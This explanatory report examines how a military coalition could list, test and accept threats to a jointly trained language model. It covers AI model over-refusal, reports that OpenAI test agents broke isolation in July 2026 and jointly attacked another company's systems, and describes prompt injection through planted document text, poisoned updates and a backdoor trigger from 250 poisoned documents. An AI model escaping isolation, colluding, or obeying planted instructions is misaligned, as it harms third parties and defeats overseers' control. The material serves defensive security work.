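Running a model more times will not help if it never produces a certain idea. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had four models attack the same test system 100 times each. Qwen reused login details from one service on another in 57 percent of its runs and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49 percent, but Claude and Gemini never did. At Qwen's rate, three runs would have a 92 percent chance of including this step at least once. Claude's result is weaker evidence than Gemini's because service failures cut short 39 of its runs. The models were carrying out attacks, and Gemini might still have named the step if asked to list possible attack steps.

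### Adding other models

Suppose three models each miss 30 percent of the threats. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same threat only 0.3³ = 2.7 percent of the time. But suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points are a blind spot that the models share. Each model then misses 10 of the remaining 80 points, or one in eight, and the share that all three miss is

0.20 + 0.80 × (1/8)³ = 0.202

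or about 20.2 percent. Out of 100 threats, the three models together would miss about 20 instead of 3, and a fourth model with the same blind spot would find practically nothing new.

No published study seems to measure this blind spot for threats to a federated system, but there is reason to doubt that models' misses are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Combining the strongest models may therefore help less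 than their separate scores suggest.

The 60 percent figure can't go into the formula above, because it measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, while the formula requires how often both are wrong. Also, two models that overlook a threat give no wrong answers to compare.

Song's experiment is closer to the coalition's problem. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 errors, 21 more than two reviews by Claude. Both models missed the other 65. Claude alone missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors (94 × 86 / 150). Their misses overlapped more than that, but adding GPT-5.4 still helped much more than running Claude again.

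GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude. Both Claude and GPT-5.4 found about half of the planted factual errors but only about a fifth of the places where a needed function was missing. That is a bad sign for the coalition, since the false report count is possible only because a check is missing. The exact figures are uncertain because Song didn't check the automatic matching by hand and had to discard one set of reviews of doubtful origin.

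Nohl's *Beyond Fable* reports much larger differences between models in security reviews of a financial application and a voting application. Four models found 53 categories of weakness between them, but all four found only two of the same categories. Nobody had validated all the findings, and one of the models reviewed only the financial application. The models also received different prompts, which can greatly change what a model finds. When Nohl split one long prompt into several steps, Claude's findings on the financial application rose from 22 to 43. Another model found different weaknesses depending on which of two other models had written its prompts. A coalition that can clear only one model for secret data could therefore get some of the benefit of a second by varying the prompts.

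#### How alike the ideas are

Listing threats is more like brainstorming than answering multiple-choice questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, and the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver.

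Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request resemble one another even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and format. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so topic and format don't seem to explain all of the similarity. Neither team compared the models with people.

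Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. About 80 percent of the answers included a river, but 36 other images also appeared, 26 of them only in answers that offered several metaphors. This suggests that asking for a long list of threats would bring out ideas that asking for only one would miss. Changing the prompt also made the answers more varied. The coalition could ask for threats that earlier runs didn't name, or for those that a supply officer would worry about. Someone would still have to check the unusual threats, since models may rarely suggest a threat because it is impossible.

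#### What agreement between models is worth

If a third model adds little, the coalition needs to know why. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 questions about cancer treatment, measuring how often the models agreed and how many more questions each added model got right. If the models mostly agree and a new one adds little, they are redundant, and a model less like them might help. If they often disagree and a new one still adds little, they probably all miss the same things. The coalition could take the same measurements using the reference lists in its benchmark.

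Agreement between models can also help reviewers recognise false threats. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched computer logs for signs of an attack. In one set of results, they raised 37 different false alarms, only one of which came from more than one model. An invented storage folder is therefore unlikely to appear on three models' lists unless the system description suggests it.

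The coalition should keep every threat that any model finds, and use agreement between models only to decide what its reviewers read first. If three models each independently find 70 percent of the threats, the three together find 97.3 percent. Keeping only the threats that two or more models find would reduce that to 78.4 percent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which presents a tool for hazard analysis, also counts everything that either of its two models covers.

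### Asking specialists

People can identify additional threats that depend on how organisations work. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) had teams list the possible harms of two AI systems. For a companion chatbot, teams with AI help listed 48 percent more harms than teams without it, and their lists scored higher on six of eight quality measures. For a specialised medical system, AI help did not improve quality. People more often thought of systemic or long-term harms, while the AI's suggestions mostly concerned the limits of the model itself. A military federation is closer to the medical system, so the coalition should expect its duty officers and supply planners to identify threats that the analysis model doesn't.

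Human help takes a lot of time. Even the students in the newspaper study spent about 25 hours on one system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a method that covers organisational and human causes as well as technical ones. It cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that had probably led to at least four major incidents.

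#### Before or after seeing the model's list

Showing specialists the model's list first saves time, but may narrow their search. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) suggests that ideas people have just read come to mind so easily that they block others. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes one experiment in which AI help made people less fixed on their first ideas, but another in which AI images led designers to produce fewer and less varied ideas.

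Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives formulas for the effect on safety analysis. Suppose the model finds a share *a* of the threats and an expert working alone finds a share *h*. If the expert reads the model's list first, the share they find together is

a + (1 − a) × s × t × h

where *t* is the share of the usual time that managers still allow and *s* is the share of the expert's ability that survives reading the list. Siddique sets *s* at 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. The 0.8 is there because the list narrows the kinds of threat the expert considers. The 0.3 assumes that the expert spends only 30 percent of the effort looking for new threats and the rest checking the model's. The 0.7 assumes that the expert drops 30 percent of any findings that the model didn't also make. With *a* = 0.65, *h* = 0.85 and *t* = 0.6, the result is 68 percent, which is worse than the expert alone.

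If the expert writes a list first and the model then adds to it, the formula is

h + (1 − h) × 0.7 × 0.7 × a

One 0.7 is the share of the model's correct additions that the expert accepts, and the other adjusts for the expert's list narrowing the model's search. The result is 90 percent. The next table compares Siddique's results with those the same formulas give for an analyst who finds only 36 percent of the threats, as the average student team did.

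| Way of working | Analyst finds 85% alone | Analyst finds 36% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 85% | 36% |
| Analyst reads the model's list first | 68% | 66% |
| Analyst lists first, then the model adds | 90% | 56% |
| Three analysts and the model work separately, then merge their lists | 88% | 82% |

A strong analyst should write down threats before seeing the model's list, but a weak one does better starting from that list, mainly because a weak analyst would otherwise reject some of the model's good additions. Working separately gives good results for both strong and weak analysts, but it takes three analysts.

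Siddique chose these values for illustration and did not measure them. The comparison also favours listing first, because it assumes that managers cut the time by 40 percent only when the expert starts from the model's list. If they made the same cut in both cases, listing first would drop from 90 to 67 percent, slightly below the alternative. The coalition would therefore lose the benefit if it asked its specialists to write their own lists but gave them too little time.

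Some participants in the brainstorming experiment also wanted to finish their own ideas before using the AI, and others turned to it when they ran out. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people produced better ideas when the model asked them questions than when it made suggestions. For the coalition, the model might ask D's engineers, "Who can verify the report count?" instead of suggesting a threat.

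### The case for a model-generated list

Speed is the usual argument for model-generated lists, and the evidence for it is good. In *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025), a model tuned for preliminary security risk analysis finished in 18 seconds and was more accurate than six of seven human experts. A general-purpose model was less accurate than the experts, but that result is old for this technology.

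Checking the list of threats takes much longer than producing it. *AegisShield* (Grofsky, 2025) compared more than 8,000 threats from an AI tool with 243 threats that experts had identified in 15 published case studies. At five minutes each, a specialist would need about 670 hours to read 8,000 threats. Grofsky reports that the tool's threats were close in meaning to the experts', but a count of the expert threats that the tool missed would be stronger evidence of coverage. ThreMoLIA's results on deliberately vulnerable applications are better evidence, though only for civilian software.

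Repeatability is harder to defend because the runs differ so much. But people's results vary too. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different diagrams of how the same system could fail, and the student teams' recall varied widely. With a model, the coalition can at least save the prompts, the model version and the description, and repeat the whole procedure with little effort each time the federation changes.

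A generated list may be most valuable to a member that has no specialist. Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, tested 58 people on two security tasks. With a language model's help, participants raised fewer false alarms about phishing emails and missed fewer intrusions. In both tasks, though, they judged material they were given and didn't have to think of anything missing. A member without a specialist would also find it hard to spot context the model had invented. That member could use the list as a first draft, but another member's specialist should review it before anyone relies on it.

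### Threats that remain

The analysis model can't use secret facts that are missing from the description it is given, however many times it runs. Specialists know some of these facts, but usually only their own country's. Suppose B knows that a contractor maintains its fuel depots, and C knows that the same contractor maintains its training server. An adversary inside that company could corrupt C's updates and learn when B is short of fuel. If both facts are secret, nobody in the coalition can connect them unless the members agree to set up a small team with access to both countries' information.

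All commercial models are weak at finding attack methods that appear in no public source, because they learn largely from public text. Adding models from other suppliers therefore helps little. Intelligence staff may know some of these methods and can add them to a list kept on a classified network, but they can't add a method that only the adversary knows.

An adversary can also adapt to the list. If the list covers 80 percent of the threats, an attacker who chose at random would pick an unlisted threat one time in five, but one who had read the list could pick an unlisted threat every time. Keeping the list secret only partly solves this, because an adversary with a rough idea of the federation could run the same public models and look for attacks missing from their output. This works better the more alike the models are. Threats that only the members' own specialists found would be harder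 to predict.

Some dangers arise only when systems interact. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI test agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and acted together against another company's live systems. A list of what each agent could do alone would not have covered what they did as a group.

The coalition's system could have a similar problem without an attacker. Suppose B's supply software orders extra fuel whenever the morning summary mentions a shortage, and B's archive stores the orders as reports. In the next round, the shared model trains on those reports and becomes slightly more likely to mention shortages, which leads to more orders. The summary, the ordering software and the archive all work as designed, so the STRIDE grid would probably miss this loop. A specialist who knew all three components might suspect it,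 but couldn't tell from the design how quickly it would grow or whether B's planners would notice before the depots were full.

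## Testing the threats and deciding whether to deploy

The coalition has to run such a loop to find out how quickly it would grow. Most threats on its list are also guesses until somebody tests them on a working copy of the system. There won't be time to test them all, so somebody has to decide which untested threats the coalition can accept.

### Turning a threat into a test

A test needs a claim that a result could prove wrong, and "the aggregator is secure" is too vague for that. For the false report count, a better claim is that even if D declares 90,000 reports and trains its copy to play down fuel shortages, the morning summary will omit no more than 5 percent of shortages.

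Engineers can check this on a small federation like the one suggested for the benchmark. This federation should not be connected to any real headquarters or training server, because the test deliberately produces a corrupted model. The engineers should also test the isolation, because the OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated too.

The omission rate describes only the summaries. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. Duty officers should therefore plan convoys from the attacked model's summaries in a second test, while observers count the convoys that leave too late.

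The coalition should agree on the pass mark before anyone sees a result, while nobody has a reason to lower it. The mark also has to allow for chance. Suppose the model omits 2 percent of shortages when nobody attacks it, and the engineers test 300 shortages and accept up to 8 omissions. The system will pass about 85 percent of the time if the attack has no effect, but only about 3 percent of the time if the attack raises the omission rate to 5 percent. The rehearsal with duty officers takes longer, so it covers fewer cases and is less precise. Even if an attack delayed a convoy on 5 percent of mornings, there would be a 36 percent chance of seeing no delay in 20 rehearsed mornings.

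The 300 summaries should come from more than one trained model. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets US procedures for operational testing of AI, notes that the same training data can produce different models on different runs, so an attack that fails against one may work against another. The engineers could train ten models, test each on 30 shortages, and investigate any model that omits far more shortages than the others.

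The manual also requires independent test data that don't overlap with the training data and that the developers never see. A tester would normally compare the two sets, but nobody in the coalition can read all the training data, so each member would have to compare the test reports with its own archive. Members should give this job to staff who don't train the model.

Every attack test also needs a matching run without the attack, to measure what the defence costs when D is honest.

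### Language models on both sides

Lee and colleagues would do much of the testing in a simulated contest between language models. A red team attacks and a blue team defends, each adapting to the other in real time, while military specialists examine the tactics and results.

In the coalition's case, the red team might begin by inflating D's report count. The blue team responds by fixing each member's share of the average. The red team then declares the true count but returns much larger changes to the parameters, so the blue team limits how far one update can move the model. Next, the red team spreads its change over several rounds. People might need weeks to work through this sequence, but language models could try many variations overnight.

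The contest ends once the federation has confirmed "adequate defensive capacity", but Lee and colleagues don't define adequate. If it means that the red team has stopped winning, the defences may be good or the red team may have run out of new attacks. The risk of mistaking the second for the first is greater if both teams use the same model, because the blue team won't prepare for attacks that the model can't generate. For example, in repeated attacks on one test system, Gemini never reused login details from one service on another, so a blue team that had practised only against Gemini might never have faced that step.

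The specialists can tell whether the attacks they see are realistic, but they can't tell from those which attacks are missing. NIST recommends competitions in which people attack real models and defences, because real adversaries keep looking for new methods and adapt them to each target. The coalition could freeze the blue team's defences when the contest ends, then give human attackers who haven't watched it a few days to break them. If the attackers quickly succeed, the agreement between the simulated sides is weak evidence that the defences are secure.

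Lee and colleagues propose a similar loop for security policy. Military experts set the priorities, and language models turn them into draft rules. Separate risk models look for threats that the rules miss and for gaps in enforcement. Policy experts compare the draft with defence standards and correct it, for example where a rule would hinder cooperation. The risk models then check whether the corrections created new weaknesses. After senior military authorities approve the result, an "AI oversight committee" reviews the technical integration and the resources required. The allies then receive the rules with a procedure for updating them.

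Checking the revised rules again is sensible, because a change that helps one ally may expose another. But the drafting and risk models could miss the same problems, just as the red and blue teams could. Lee and colleagues don't explain who decides when the allies disagree, and disagreement seems likely because one rule would limit A's control of the aggregator.

### SABER

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme to test attacks on military AI in realistic conditions. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), says that most earlier research gave attackers "pristine control" of a model's input and full access to its parameters, usually without examining how an adversary would get either. DARPA therefore treats the laboratory results as an upper limit on what attacks can do and wants to know how close attacks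 come to that limit in practice.

This is reasonable for a single attack, but several attacks combined may do more damage than any one of them did in the laboratory. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks to cause real harm.

SABER will build a red team of contractors and government specialists. According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, the team will assess autonomous ground and aerial systems that could enter service within one to three years. The team can use physical objects, cyber attacks, electronic warfare and attacks designed for AI, as long as the harm comes through the system's AI and not, for example, from breaking into a vehicle's steering directly.

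DARPA's 24-month SABER programme has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments of about a week. In the first exercise, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle travelling to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail reconnaissance or strike missions. The team receives no passwords, ready-made backdoors or copy of the model's parameters before an attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will compare different levels of access.

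The coalition should make the same comparison. If its human attackers spend a week failing to get into D's training server, they will have tested only the first step of the pathway. A second group should start with control of the server so that it can test the later steps.

DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the attack's time and cost, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three weights (θ) add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to exceed its starting value by 10 percent in the second experiment of each exercise, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth.

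Suppose P has a weight of 0.5, T and C have weights of 0.25 each, and the attack leaves the vehicle with 80 percent of its speed. If T and C are both 0.6, the score is 1 / (0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 1.43. If the red team reduces both to 0.2, the score rises to 1 / (0.4 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 2. The team has reached the 40 percent target without slowing the vehicle further.

The formula suits a programme for building a good red team, but a commander can't use it to decide whether to field the vehicle. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, calls the inverse of the score a proxy for operational security risk. The inverse falls as an attack does more damage, so a lower number would have to mean a higher risk. The coalition needs a separate pass mark for its own system.

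SABER had awarded contracts by October 2026, but no results from its exercises appear to be public. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates an award to BAE Systems to 1 February, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) puts the award's value at $3.9 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. Under the original schedule, two of the eight experiments would fall before October if the 24 months began with BAE's award, but only one would if they began with Kitware's announcement. DARPA must approve anything the contractors publish, so the results may stay secret.

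Even if SABER's results were published, they would help the coalition only indirectly, because SABER excludes language models and concentrates on AI that interprets sensor data. SABER also doesn't aim to improve defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the teams whose systems it attacks.

### Official requirements

The US rules for operational testing do not cover the coalition's shared model. The 2024 manual covers AI performance under adversarial attack and requires testing to continue after a system enters service, but it expressly excludes generative AI until suitable procedures mature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) address earlier, developmental testing, but they give advice instead of setting requirements. The latter includes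 adversarial and continuous testing among its methods.

The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has a broader rule for cyber security. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a manual in force since 25 February 2026 requires cyber testing of all the department's systems, from early research to updates after fielding. The results inform the decision to authorise a system to operate. The testing should cover a language model's servers and connections, but a standard cyber test could pass a system whose summaries hide fuel shortages.

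In the defence act of December 2025, Congress gave the department 180 days to write a cyber security policy for AI and required a report on threats by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Another section requires security standards for the department's AI, which Lawfare says will become conditions of the relevant procurement contracts. The last measure, due by June 2027, comes closest to the coalition's needs. It is a department-wide framework for assessing AI models that must include testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

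NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to test the safety, security and robustness of AI within its intended uses and throughout its life, through NATO or national certification. This is a principle, so the allies still need a test method and a pass mark. Until the American framework exists, the coalition will probably have to write its own test plan and ask each member whether the plan also satisfies national rules.

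### Protecting the analysis

An adversary who obtained a finished threat analysis would learn where to attack, which defences to expect and which threats nobody has tested. The coalition should therefore classify the analysis at least as highly as the system it describes. It should give the same protection to drafts, prompts, logs, corrupted test models and the database that the analysis model searches. SABER similarly requires anyone who attends its exercises to hold at least a Secret clearance.

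This limits where the coalition can run the analysis model.

| Location | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | Access to the strongest models | The supplier's computers process the system description and the threats |
| Shared classified network | One cleared team can see all four members' descriptions | Approval takes work, and the choice of models may be small |
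| Each member's own machines | The description stays with its owner | No single analysis covers pathways that cross from one member to another |

Vannevar Labs' *Deploying Agentic AI at Talisman Sabre 25* (2025) gives an idea of how long the classified option takes. It reports that test users could open the company's application on JWICS, a top-secret US network, in less than four weeks. However, the company used a system that already had security approval, and it acknowledges that running powerful AI on a secure local server is technically difficult. A coalition would also need a network that all four members are allowed to use.

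Members can run only models whose parameters they can obtain on their own machines, and in the tests on cars such models drafted less feasible attack pathways than closed models did. Splitting the work across locations seems best. Each member could analyse its own network locally, and a small cleared team could then look for pathways between members on a shared classified network. The coalition could still use a commercial service for general questions about federated learning that reveal nothing about its system.

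#### Refusals

Some models may refuse to help, because an attacker and a defender can ask the same question about how to corrupt an update. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They work for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. The company gave six models 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The most permissive, an open model, gave a harmful answer to 44 percent of them. All the closed frontier models stayed below 16 percent, and the best two below 1 percent.

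These figures don't measure how often the closed models refuse defenders. A model could score below 1 percent because it judges requests well, or because it rejects almost anything that mentions an attack. Oathout and colleagues test for this by writing requests on one topic in four ways and checking whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The coalition could run the same test with questions about report counts before it chooses an analysis model.

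Saying that the request comes from a defender may not prevent a refusal, since Oathout and colleagues' graders ignore such claims and look at what the user asks for. Most threat design needs only a description of the mechanism, the harm and the defence, so the coalition can leave out requests for working attack code. Its test engineers do need working attacks, and may have to write them themselves or arrange special access with a supplier. The system should record any refusal as a refusal, because an empty answer in the STRIDE grid would look as if the model had considered the question and found no threat.

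#### Planted text

The analysis model reads manuals, incident reports and system descriptions, and an adversary could plant instructions in any of them. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* mentions an experiment in which hidden instructions in outside content made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. Similarly, an instruction planted in a supplier's manual could make the model leave D's training server out of its analysis. The resulting threat list would look normal but contain no threats to that server.

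The model should therefore have no way to send information out or change files, and staff should record where each document came from. They can also check a suspect document by comparing runs with and without it, but they need several of each because the threat lists vary between runs anyway. If threats to D's server appear only when the manual is left out, someone should read the manual closely.

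### Sharing weaknesses with allies

Allies that share their lists can find dangers that none of them would see alone, such as the contractor that maintains both B's fuel depots and C's training server. They can also avoid repeating work. If B finds a flaw in software that all four members use, the others can fix it before an adversary uses it against them. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, written for the British government, recommends sharing more information with allies about threats, incidents and new attack methods.

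RAND also finds that if British AI systems seem vulnerable to attack, Britain's defence becomes less credible to allies as well as adversaries, which gives states a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses. D may worry that a frank list will reduce its influence in the coalition or give A an excuse to exclude its data. A shared list could also leak from any of four places, and a member that leaves the coalition will still know the others' weaknesses.

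Suspicion can also grow because, as RAND notes, people may struggle to tell an ordinary AI malfunction from a deliberate attack. If the others know that D's server has a weakness, they may blame D for the next strange update even if the radar format caused it.

Members can get most of the benefit without sharing everything. D could tell all the others that an intruder might inflate D's report count, and what limit would prevent this. Only the cleared team needs to know how an intruder could get into D's server. The members should agree on who will be told what before the analysis begins, because a member that has just discovered an embarrassing weakness will be tempted to argue for secrecy.

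### The decision record

When the tests are over, the coalition should be able to put its decision on one page. A fictional record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **System** | Shared model, version 7. Four members; A runs the aggregator. |
| **Decision** | Use for morning supply summaries for six months. Officers check the original fuel messages before they delay a convoy. |
| **Tested: false report count from D** | Passed. With fixed shares, summaries omitted 6 of 300 shortages (limit: 8). |
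| **Tested: planted text in a field report** | Failed at first, with 41 of 300 omitted. Passed with 7 after engineers added a program that compares summaries with the original messages. |
| **Tested: extraction of secrets** | Version 6 failed by repeating 3 of 200 marker sentences from members' data. Members removed depot locations and retrained. Version 7 repeated none. |
| **Tested: aggregator outage** | Passed. Version 7 kept producing summaries for two days. |
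| **Accepted untested: hidden trigger** | Nobody knows which phrase to test. The comparison program should catch omitted fuel shortages, but not other errors. |
| **Accepted untested: two members acting together** | Intelligence staff consider this unlikely. |
| **Accepted untested: A alters the final model** | B tests each release, but a clean result is weak evidence. |
| **Signed** | The headquarters commander, for the operational risk. Each member's security officer, for that member's network. B's head of testing, for the results. |
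| **Repeat after** | A new member, a new task or a new base model. Run a shorter set of tests after any further training. |

The commander signs for the operational risk because the headquarters will have to deal with a late convoy. B signs for the test results because A runs the aggregator and shouldn't certify its own work. Each untested threat also needs a reason and a signature, so that a later reader can tell whether the coalition accepted it or forgot it.

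All the passing results have to come from version 7. When the members removed the depot locations and retrained, they produced a different model, so the engineers had to repeat the tests that version 6 had already passed. For the same reason, the coalition can't rely on version 7's results if it runs more rounds of federated learning during the six months.

A new member changes how much influence each member has on the shared model. If E joins with 100,000 reports, as many as the other four members combined, E has half the influence and D's share falls from a tenth to a twentieth. The test of a hostile D then no longer covers the worst case, and the coalition also needs a description of E's network.

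A pass mark set for one task can be unsafe for a new one, even if the model stays the same. The headquarters may tolerate a summary that omits 2 percent of fuel shortages, because most units have some fuel in reserve, but it shouldn't tolerate the same omission rate if the model starts summarising reports of minefields.

A new base model (the general language model that the members train further on their own reports) requires the most work. Its supplier will have trained it on public text that the coalition can't inspect. ExecutiveGov describes research by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger. That trigger only made the model produce gibberish, but a new base model could arrive with a more harmful one. The coalition would have to repeat every test and decide again which threats it is willing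 to leave untested.
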